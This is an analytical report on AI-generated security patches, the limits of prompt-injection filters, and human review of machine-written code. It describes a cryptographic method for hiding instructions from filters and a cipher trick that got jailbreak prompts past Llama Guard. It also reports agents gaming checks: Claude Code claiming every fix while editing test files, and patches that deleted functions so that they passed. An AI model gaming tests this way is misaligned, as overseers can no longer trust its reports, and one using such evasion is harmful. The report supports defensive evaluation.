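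The calculation assumes one attempt per flaw, but coding agents usually keep trying until a patch passes. Suppose an agent cannot fix a particular flaw, and each of its bad patches has a 30% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the first five passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Wu and colleagues report a similar effect in two earlier repair tools, where a wider search could reduce the number of correct repairs because the tool stopped at an early plausible patch. *PatchIsland* reports the same problem with some of its agents, which quickly produced patches that deleted a function or returned early. These passed when a project had few tests. Because the system submits the first patch that passes, the team gave priority to the agents most likely to write correct ones.

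### Why SQL injection had a cure

With prompt injection, there is no faulty line of code to patch. A comparison with SQL injection, an older attack that programmers know how to prevent, shows why. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the shop's website builds a query by pasting a customer's surname into a line of SQL. An attacker can enter a surname containing a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and follow it with SQL that the database executes. Rejecting suspicious surnames is a poor defence, partly because real surnames such as O'Brien contain the same character.

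Parameterised queries solve the problem. The website sends the database a command with a blank where the surname goes. The database works out the structure of the command before filling in the blank, so whatever the attacker types is treated as a surname.

This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find that engineers contained other old vulnerabilities where data could turn into commands by changing how systems handle data, rather than by recognizing malicious input better. Natural language has no comparable grammar to separate the shop's instructions from the customer's email, and models are trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training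 reliably taught models to keep instructions and data apart.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same argument on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes there that a model only predicts the "next token" (fragment of text) and has no built-in concept of data or instructions. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that outsiders can always trick into misusing its privileges, and limiting what it is allowed to do. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

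OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The post compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI sells the agent. Both positions are expert judgements, and neither proves that a model with separate channels for instructions and data is impossible.

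### What a filter cannot guarantee

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses the reasoning behind Rice's theorem to prove a limit on filters for a model's output. For a model that could produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. An algorithm can easily check whether a text contains a phrase from a fixed list, but no algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it would do something harmful if run as a program. When no algorithm can decide what a policy forbids, every filter for that policy makes infinitely many mistakes.

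This result is less serious than it sounds, because there are infinitely many possible texts and the filter's mistakes could all fall on ones that nobody ever sends. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. They recommend that a policy state the tolerated error rate, the expected pattern of use and the adversary.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study an attacker who exploits a filter's limited computing time. The work was later published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and an attacker such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from the harmless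 ones.

The proof hides an instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and picks a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes apparently has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times, and extra computers don't speed this up. The attacker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. He uses the solution as a key to encrypt the malicious instruction.

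The attacker then has to make the encrypted instruction look like an ordinary message. A language model picks each word partly at random, so its text depends on the random numbers it used. The attacker generates a harmless-looking message using the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in place of those numbers. The target model recovers both from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this message from a harmless one.

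The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals and uses much less computation than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs for t steps and the filter for t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is one half, the filter for a model that runs for a million steps would run for a thousand. Companies do tend to use small, fast filters to save money and avoid delays.

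The most questionable part of the proof is the target model, which Ball and colleagues construct themselves. Ordinary models don't search their input for hidden puzzles. The team replies that a filter built without access to a model's internals should work for every model, and that real models already decode simple ciphers. In a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, Meta's Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and 88% after the team shifted each letter along the alphabet. The experiment shows that a model can decode what a filter overlooks. But this result falls far short of the theorem, because scrambled text looks suspicious and a filter could block it. The percentages count all prompts that passed the filter, whether or not they caused harm.

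Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies only when judging the harm is very hard, as with a business plan whose consequences emerge years later. The shop could often do better, because software can compare a reply with the orders database and check whether it contains another customer's address, at least if the attacker hasn't made the assistant disguise the address.

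*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains another impossibility proof, for a wrapper that rewrites unsafe prompts and leaves safe ones unchanged. If the rewriting is continuous, meaning that small changes in a prompt cause only small changes in the result, some prompt on the boundary of safety must pass through unchanged. The proof does not cover detectors that can refuse an email outright, as most runtime products do.

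### When attacks are rare

A detector with high measured accuracy can also be impractical, because most inputs are harmless. Suppose the shop's assistant receives a million inputs, 100 of them malicious. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 95 of the attacks but also block 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs.

Fewer than one in 100 of the blocked messages is an attack. If the shop's staff checked them for genuine customers, they would read about 105 harmless messages for every malicious one. For attacks to make up half of what the detector blocks, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The shop could reach that rate by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

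The 95% detection rate gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give the attacker a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, however. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The measured rates were probably lower because some test cases were much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts kept failing on those.

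### When two stages fail together

Combining fixes with filters ought to help, since an attacker then has to get past both. It is tempting to multiply the failure rates. If a patch has a 10% chance of leaving the flaw open and a filter has a 5% chance of missing the attack, the product is 0.5%. But the correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(patch fails) × P(filter fails, given that the patch failed).

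The last term is 0.5% only if the two failures are independent. If the patch has also failed in every case the filter misses, the chance that both fail is 5%, ten times higher.

A closed loop creates this dependence when its stages rely on the same diagnosis. If the platform overlooks the shop's tracking numbers, the patch, the supplied test and a firewall rule written from the same finding all fail on the same request. Wu and colleagues describe this risk when a model writes its own tests, which can repeat the misunderstanding that produced the bad patch.

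If the earlier example had a second gate with the same pass rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first gate's, 78% of the fixes that passed both would be correct. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first gate, the figure would stay at 53%.

An attacker who searches makes the problem worse. Multiplying the rates, even correctly, gives the chance that a randomly chosen attack passes both stages, but the attacker needs to find only one that does, however rare. Feedback can make the search much shorter. Suppose two independent filters each pass one attempt in 20. An attacker guessing blindly needs about 400 attempts on average to pass both. If the attacker can see which filter stopped each attempt, and can adjust the attack to the second filter without undoing what fooled the first, the average falls to about 40.

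Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that detectors should therefore look for different kinds of evidence, such as a sudden change in writing style or a resemblance to known attacks. In his test, 20 short inputs designed to evade the writing-style detector cut its detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors still caught them all. This is only weak support for combining detectors, because the inputs were not designed to beat the whole set, and catching 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 14%.

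The main reply to all these results is that a beatable defence can still be worth having, because each layer makes attacks harder. OpenAI makes this case for Atlas. It trained a model to attack its own agent. The model tries each injection in a simulator, then revises it after seeing how the agent reacts. It can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, so OpenAI hopes to find and block new attacks first. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed requests may notice them early. If the shop locked out attackers after five failures, an attacker with an independent 5% chance per attempt would succeed 23% of the time instead of almost always.

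The strength of this reply depends on where the attacker can practise. On the shop's live assistant, every failed attempt takes time and risks discovery. An attacker who can buy or download the same filter can fail thousands of times in private and send the shop only the version that works. Munirathinam assumes that attackers can read a detector's code and thresholds, and places more trust in defences that use information private to each installation, such as a record of recent suspicious messages from the same sender. The ownership check in the shop's API doesn't need this secrecy, because practice at rewording emails doesn't help an attacker get past it.

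## Experiments on machine-written security fixes

Researchers who test language models on fixing real vulnerabilities report success rates from about 25% to more than 80%. Their experiments use different flaws, tools and definitions of success. Most researchers count any plausible patch as a success.

### Six difficult flaws

The 26% in the earlier calculation comes from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) by 1Password, which makes a password manager. The company's research group, Off-by-1 Labs, chose six vulnerabilities in open-source software such as the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. A complete fix for any of them has to change several files, functions or code paths. The group picked recent flaws because the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training.

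Two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability. The prompts varied, and some gave a wrong cause for the flaw or wrong advice about fixing it. The group then discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full results for the other 6,080:

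| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one exploit path open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The group had expected more than 67% of patches to succeed. Some changes in behaviour were subtle. For example, a patch might reject valid inputs along with malicious ones, or replace a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones.

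More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were also fragile, because they blocked the route to dangerous code but left the code in place. In Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications, user text could reach a component that executes expressions. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted version, so it no longer matters which characters an attacker uses. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that only 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

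The quality of the diagnosis also affected the success rate, but 1Password has published two very different sets of figures. In August, it reported a success rate of 65% with sound guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. 1Password's own page, which mentions updates made on 26 October, now gives 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, without explaining the change.

The difference matters for closed-loop platforms. Data Theorem argues that a small model can write the fix because the research is already complete after discovery. This design is promising if sound guidance raises success to 65%, but if it raises success only to 31%, barely above the overall average of 26%, most patches will still be bad even when the diagnosis is right. In both versions, a wrong diagnosis does a lot of damage.

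flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post about the full paper, raises a more basic problem. According to the post, the two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches reintroduced a known bug, and the graders caught 24 of them. The official fix that served as the answer key contained the same bug. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches that took the right approach moved the vulnerability instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

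The flyingpenguin post calls the 1Password report disinformation, but the errors it lists made the models look better than they were. If the post describes those errors accurately, the true share of clean fixes for those two flaws is lower than reported. The graders could have erred in the other direction on the remaining four, so 26% is a rough figure. The study also lacks a human baseline, as flyingpenguin correctly points out. The Linux maintainers' own first fix was faulty, and without knowing how often human developers get such fixes right, it is hard to say how much worse the models are.

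### From a single prompt to an agent

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) obtained a figure close to 1Password's on older and more varied flaws. The experiment used 64 Java vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a public collection in which each flaw comes with an exploit test, the project's test suite and a human-written fix. The model received the vulnerable code and the name of the weakness, and had to return the corrected code in a single reply, without searching the rest of the project or running the tests. Al-Maamari calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash in the description of the set-up, both of which belong to Google's line of faster, cheaper models.

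The model wrote five patches for each flaw, and 319 were usable for the analysis. Of these, 79 (24.8%) passed every check, 164 failed both the exploit test and the functional tests, and 42 did not compile. Another 33, the most worrying group, passed the functional tests although the exploit still worked. A company that relied on its ordinary test suite would have accepted these patches, which made up 29% of all those that passed the functional tests.

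Al-Maamari calls the 79 patches fully correct, but they passed a finite set of tests and a scan, which makes them plausible as this report uses the term. The share of correct patches could be lower.

Success depended heavily on the type of flaw. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops but none of the input-validation flaws, although 95% of its patches for those flaws compiled. Permission flaws are the most similar to the missing check in the shop's orders API. For these, 15% of patches succeeded and 35% passed the functional tests but left the hole open. These percentages come from only 20 patches for four flaws, so they are very rough, but they make sense. In the shop, the functional tests check that a customer can see her own order, and they pass whether or not she can also see someone else's.

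A vice-president of the security company Veracode draws a similar distinction in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. He says automation can easily patch SQL injection, but cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view, can often be exploited in several ways. Blocking them all may require more context or a person's judgement. In Al-Maamari's test, 17% of cross-site scripting patches succeeded.

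Al-Maamari also concludes that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help, because only one of the 319 patches scored between 0.8 and 1 on a scale of partial success. This inference is weak because half of the score depends on an exploit test that a patch either passes or fails, so a patch that fails it cannot score above 0.5, however close it came to passing. Al-Maamari also never tried showing the model the result of a failed test and asking for another patch.

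Agents do get that second chance. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on 19 Java vulnerabilities from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Each system received the source code, an input that triggered the flaw, the functional tests and the code change that introduced the flaw. The code change is a strong hint because it narrows the search to a few recently changed lines.

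Three of the designs were built for patching. One followed a fixed sequence of steps, another used a single agent that chose its own next action, and the third divided the work between specialised agents. The three designs fixed between 8 and 13 of the 19 flaws, depending on the design and the model. Claude Code, which is not specialised for patching, fixed 16.

Of the three patching designs, the one that divided the work between agents had both the best result, 13 flaws patched with GPT-5, and the worst, 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also used Sonnet 4.5, so its lead over the other Sonnet systems came from the software around the model. It could write and run its own scripts to explore a project, but it used the most tokens.

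Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. When Xu and colleagues ran the full test suites themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed functional tests or the agent had modified the test files. A validation gate therefore has to run outside the agent's control, on tests the agent cannot edit. Data Theorem's demonstration, by contrast, leaves the supplied test to the coding agent.

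The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 70 vulnerabilities in open-source projects for the 2025 final. According to Xu and colleagues, the finalists' systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). These totals appear to combine the results of all seven finalists, so a company that bought one of the systems should expect it to find and patch a smaller share. As Xu and colleagues describe the patching task, a patch only has to be plausible.

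### How a bad patch passes

A flaw in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files, shows how a patch can pass such checks without repairing the cause. The library unpacks compressed sound in blocks. Its code assumes that each block contains a short header followed by a whole number of equally sized groups of bytes. A malformed file can state a block size that breaks this rule, and the program then writes past the end of the memory reserved for the sound. In simplified form, the faulty line and four possible patches look like this:

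```
// The faulty line: n can run past the end of samples
samples[n] = next_value;

// Patch A: blocks only the reported input
if (block_size == 1027) return ERROR;

// Patch B: removes the feature
return ERROR;   // refuse every file in this format

// Patch C: silences the crash
if (n < total) samples[n] = next_value;

// Patch D: repairs the cause
if (block_size < 4 * channels ||
    (block_size - 4 * channels) % (4 * channels) != 0)
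    return ERROR;
```

Patch A stops an exploit that uses a block size of 1,027, but the attacker can switch to 1,026. Patch B stops every attack on this code, but users can no longer open their recordings. It still passes the tests if the suite contains no file in this format. Patch C prevents the bad write, but the program still accepts the malformed file, and any other code that trusts the stated block size may also fail. Patch D rejects the file before any code uses the wrong size.

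Wang and colleagues describe this flaw when they compare Codex, which wrote a patch like C, with Kumushi, which wrote D. Patches A and B are illustrations, but both types occur in practice. Three of Codex's patches in the same study blocked only the observed form of input, and some of *PatchIsland*'s agents passed weak tests by deleting a function.

Codex worked out the check in patch D before writing its own patch, but after reading more of the surrounding code, it instead added a guard where the program crashed. Wang and colleagues blame irrelevant code for this kind of drift. They also examined 24 flaws that an earlier tool, PatchAgent, had failed to patch in ten attempts each. For nine of them, PatchAgent looked at the right line and then edited something else.

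Kumushi tries to prevent this by narrowing down which functions may contain the flaw before the model writes a patch. It uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs, to produce many variants of the original crash. It then ranks the functions involved and gives the model the 20 most suspicious. In a test on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, with both tools using GPT-5.2, Kumushi produced a plausible patch for 85.4% of the flaws and Codex for 86.0%.

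Three raters then judged whether each of these patches repaired the cause or only a symptom. They found that 85% of Kumushi's plausible patches and 78% of Codex's repaired the cause. That gap could be due to chance, although the raters significantly favoured Kumushi when they compared the two tools' patches directly. Of the 57 symptom fixes, 20 were guards where the program crashed, as in patch C. The raters were graduate students in software security, and any two of them agreed on more than 80% of patches, so their judgements are fairly consistent but open to dispute.

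Kumushi's approach has limits too. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, a crash came from a mistake far away in the compiler. Kumushi only added a guard where the crash happened. Codex wrote a program to decode the compiler's output, found that one instruction was a byte too long for its place, and traced the crash to the compiler mistake. Codex also cost less, averaging $0.86 per flaw compared with Kumushi's $4.02.

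### Flaws in software that contains a language model

The experiments described so far concern conventional software, but closed-loop platforms also protect applications built on language models. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five researchers read the records and kept 116 for a test of automatic repair.

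Of the 116 flaws in AI software, 75 are ordinary flaws that an attacker can exploit without the language model. An example is letting an outsider write files to any folder. The other 41 can be exploited only through something the model does, and more than half of those 41 are of critical severity.

One of the 41 was in Langroid, a framework for building AI agents. An attacker could get Langroid's document-chat agent to put a malicious expression into its plan for querying data. Langroid then passed the expression to a function that can execute text as code, which could give the attacker control of the machine. A patch can restrict or remove that function. The attacker may still be able to make the model write the expression, but the software will no longer run it.

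A code fix can therefore remove part of a prompt-injection weakness by changing what the surrounding software does with the model's output. In 20 of the 41 flaws, the software executed code or expressions the model had written, and in seven it ran model-written database queries. In four others it displayed web content from the model unsafely, and in three it parsed the model's output unsafely.

The last seven flaws are harder to patch because the application depends on the model being free to choose which tool to use or to fill in the details of a privileged action. In the shop, a patch could stop the assistant from sending order details to anyone except the customer who placed the order, but it couldn't stop the assistant from promising a refund.

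Ma and colleagues built their tests around the same boundary. When an exploit depended on a model's reply, they replayed a fixed malicious payload in its place, because replies vary from run to run. A patch passes if the software handles the payload safely. The test doesn't measure how easily an attacker can get the model to produce that payload.

The team tested five repair agents with four models each, for 20 combinations. On average, first-attempt success was 10.8% lower for flaws that involve the model than for other types. The hardest categories were database queries, tool use and the display of output, and 16 of the 20 combinations fixed no flaws in at least one of these. Each category had only four to seven flaws, so a score of zero is limited evidence that a combination cannot fix that type of flaw.

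On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. This is to be expected when the dangerous feature is also the useful one. If an agent answers questions by running expressions, a patch that blocks all expressions is safe but stops the agent from doing its job. The agent still works if the patch blocks only a few suspicious words, but it remains vulnerable.

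### Misleading bug reports

Repair agents are also built on language models, and they read text that outsiders may have written. In SWExploit (2025), researchers gave repair agents misleading bug reports. The agents produced patches that passed the tests but were vulnerable, and the attack's success rate reached 0.91.

An ordinary validation gate is poorly suited to catching a newly added vulnerability, because the replayed exploit checks only the reported flaw and the test suite checks that the program still works. A fresh scan might find the vulnerability if the scanner recognises its type. A platform that fixes only flaws its own scanner has demonstrated gives outsiders less opportunity to influence its patches than one that also accepts public bug reports. On either platform, 1Password's results with wrong guidance suggest that a misleading description can ruin a patch even when nobody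 intends harm.

### Objections to the experiments

The small number of flaws tested limits these experiments more than the number of patches does. 1Password's 6,080 patches covered only six vulnerabilities, which the group chose because they were hard to fix, so the results are much more informative about those six than about others. Xu and colleagues tested 19 flaws. If those were a random sample of similar flaws, Claude Code's 16 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 94%.

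The choice of flaws can also make the task too easy. A small benchmark on the blog giovannigatti uses 20 vulnerabilities that, its creator admits, lean towards compact, self-contained fixes. Wang and colleagues used only flaws that crash a program, which gives a repair tool a clear signal of failure and a place to start. The flaw in the shop's API gives no such signal, because the API returns another customer's order without crashing.

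The official fixes may also have been in the models' training data, a reasonable concern for Vul4J because its flaws date from 2012 to 2021. Al-Maamari replies that a model that had memorized the fixes would have done better than 24.8%, which is fair, but memorization could still have helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues used models released before the competition data became public. 1Password chose new flaws and still had to discard 400 attempts, because an agent with internet access can look up the answer. Any such help makes the published rates too optimistic for a company's private code, where there is no official fix to memorize or find.

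CyberScoop notes that 1Password did not test newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which their makers describe as much stronger at security work. The experiments described here therefore can't show how well those models write fixes.

Vendors could also object that 1Password measured patches straight from the model, before any proper validation gate. 1Password partly accepts this. It used default tool settings and cost limits, and says feedback after publication suggested these constraints may have reduced the agents' performance. Anthropic, whose model was in the test, recommended checking patches by running them instead of reading them, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now. If a gate rejected nearly all the bad patches, a 26% success rate would affect cost more than safety, and at $2 to $3 per attempt, a company could afford many failures.

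### What stronger gates catch

Wang and colleagues' results show how much stricter testing can help. Kumushi and Codex together produced 349 patches that passed the usual checks. The team then fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours with variants of the original crash, which eliminated 44. The raters classed 57 of the remaining 305 as symptom fixes.

| Gate | Patches that pass | Patches that repair the cause | Share |
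|---|---|---|---|
| Build, known exploit and tests | 349 | 248 | 71% |
| The same, plus 12 hours of fuzzing | 305 | 248 | 81% |

Fuzzing therefore raised the share of good patches by ten percentage points, but caught fewer than half of the 101 patches that failed either standard. This assumes that all 44 patches it eliminated were bad, although fuzzing sometimes triggers a different flaw from the one under repair. Also, not every patch that fixes only the symptom leaves an exploitable flaw. But nearly one in five of the patches that passed all these tests left the underlying defect in place, which is a high rate for fixes that nobody will review.

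Meta (2025) combines fuzzing with differential testing in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for C and C++ repairs. Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what they do. It can catch patches that remove a feature, which fuzzing for crashes would miss. The benchmark has verified fixes to compare patches with, but a company patching a new flaw has no correct version to use.

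Exploits can also guide a repair in progress. In the multi-agent design that Xu and colleagues tested, a patch that fails a check goes back to an agent that analyses what went wrong. Most successful repairs with GPT-5 took between 5 and 8 calls to the agents, but fixing an infinite loop in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, took 60. Claude Code failed on the same flaw because it stopped after its first change without trying all the supplied exploits. Retrying does not reliably produce a fix, since the same design fixed only 8 of the 19 flaws with Sonnet 4.5.

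If the set of exploits is fixed, the patch writer can still tailor its patches to those exploits. A tool that keeps looking for new exploits, like the one in *P2Patch*, is closer to a real attacker. If the platform passes each new exploit back to the patch writer, the patch writer also has a specific problem to fix.

Writing the tests will be the main obstacle for many companies. The benchmark on giovannigatti was meant to use maintainers' own tests, but many fixes came with none. Claude Sonnet wrote the missing tests, which were kept only if they failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. A company facing a new flaw can confirm that a test detects it, but can't confirm that the test would accept a correct patch until it has one.

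## Studies of people reviewing security fixes

Removing human review is risky if reviewers catch most bad patches, but it saves time and adds little risk if they approve almost everything. In the most relevant experiment, reviewers found about half of the security flaws in a change when told to look for security problems, and far fewer without that instruction.

### What reviewers catch

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change containing two vulnerabilities. One revealed sensitive information in an error message. The other was the use of MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly, to protect passwords.

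| Instructions | Found the error-message flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, and the checklists added nothing significant. One person who missed the MD5 flaw wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A closed-loop platform could encourage that assumption, because reviewers know a security product has already tested the patch.

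Reviewers of a security patch know that its purpose is security, so the higher figures are probably the better guide. But Braz and colleagues put both flaws in the code under review, whereas an incomplete patch often leaves the flaw in code it doesn't change. In the shop, a reviewer would see a sensible new check on order numbers and would have to remember that the API also accepts tracking numbers.

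Some flaws are hard to find even when reviewers know there is one. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who had missed a flaw were told it existed and tried again. The odds of finding it were six times higher for SQL injection than for another kind of input-validation flaw, which many reviewers still missed.

### Writing fixes with and without a model

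People also write incomplete patches. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists examples from PyYAML, Pillow and Django, three widely used Python packages. In PyYAML, the incomplete fix later allowed attackers to run their own code.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model makes such mistakes more or less common. It reports the results of a pilot and a plan for an experiment with 60 freelance developers. In the pilot, eight PhD students each tried to repair four vulnerable programs, two by hand and two with help from GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model. They had 20 minutes per program and could run a visible set of tests as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether the same flaw could still be exploited in other ways.

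| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all functional and security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed the functional tests but not the security tests | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Biolo and colleagues expected the model to produce more superficial fixes, but the pilot's results went slightly in the opposite direction. The difference was only one or two patches, too few to be real evidence for either view. The time saving is also doubtful, because more of the assisted attempts ran out of time.

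The pilot did not measure confidence, and the main study will ask only how helpful people found the model. But the students reported trusting its output with little checking because they didn't understand the database systems. Biolo and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on writing code. In one with 47 people, those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. In another, 76 people used a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, and they relied on it despite warnings. In a third, an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems, so the effect depends on the task.

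SecureFlag, a company that sells security training, has a far larger dataset. According to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*, it analysed 805,663 attempts by developers to fix flaws in its exercises over two years, and about a quarter failed. About three in ten attempts failed for access control, which includes the missing check in the shop's API. Some developers disabled the control they were supposed to apply, and others made cosmetic changes that left the flaw in place. They were also less likely than usual to ask for a hint, which suggests that many thought they had succeeded.

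ITPro's headline overstates the data. A developer who fails an exercise might still fix the same flaw at work, where they have colleagues, tests and more attempts. SecureFlag also profits from the conclusion that developers need training. Most importantly, it measured how well people write fixes rather than how well they review them. Its technology chief, Emilio Pinna, argues that developers who can't fix a flaw can't reliably verify an AI's fix either. That is plausible but unproven, and checking a fix is often easier than writing one. Someone who couldn't write the shop's patch could still test it by requesting a stranger's order by tracking number and seeing what comes back, if they thought to try it.

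### Trust in machine-written code

Developers say they are suspicious of AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Of these, 65% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If still uncertain, 44% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

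*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions with 14 developers. Most did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, but none mentioned security in their first prompt to the assistant, and only two noticed security problems that nobody had pointed out.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested 385 people, who had to accept or reject a proposed revision labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Marking a patch as machine-written therefore seems unlikely to make reviewers more careful, and they may be least reliable on complex patches, where a company needs them most.

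### Review when the volume doubles

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

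| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

By these figures, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Both before and after, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but there is no record of it.

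He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Bug fixes followed AI-written changes more often than they followed other changes, but so did new features, by nearly the same margin, apparently because the developers were busier.

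These results are fairly good evidence that the extra code did not suddenly cause many visible failures, but they provide very little evidence about security. Developers revert a change when they notice it causing trouble. If a patch crashed the shop's checkout, someone would revert it within hours, but a patch that left tracking numbers exposed would cause no crash or complaint. Even after someone found the hole, the team would probably add a second fix, because reverting the first would reopen the route through order numbers. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

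The company is an extreme case, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI and finds a weaker pattern. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the code. Among the heaviest users of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so part of the difference reflects the habits of the people who adopt agents most eagerly.

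### A second model as reviewer

If people can't keep up, a company could have another model review the patch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested model reviewers on 1,800 code changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. On the 1,000 changes from public projects, the best reviewer, an agent running Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Five months earlier, Opus 4.6 had reached 47.7%.

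The Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure is a good reason to use a model as an additional reviewer, because those bugs had got past whatever review the change received.

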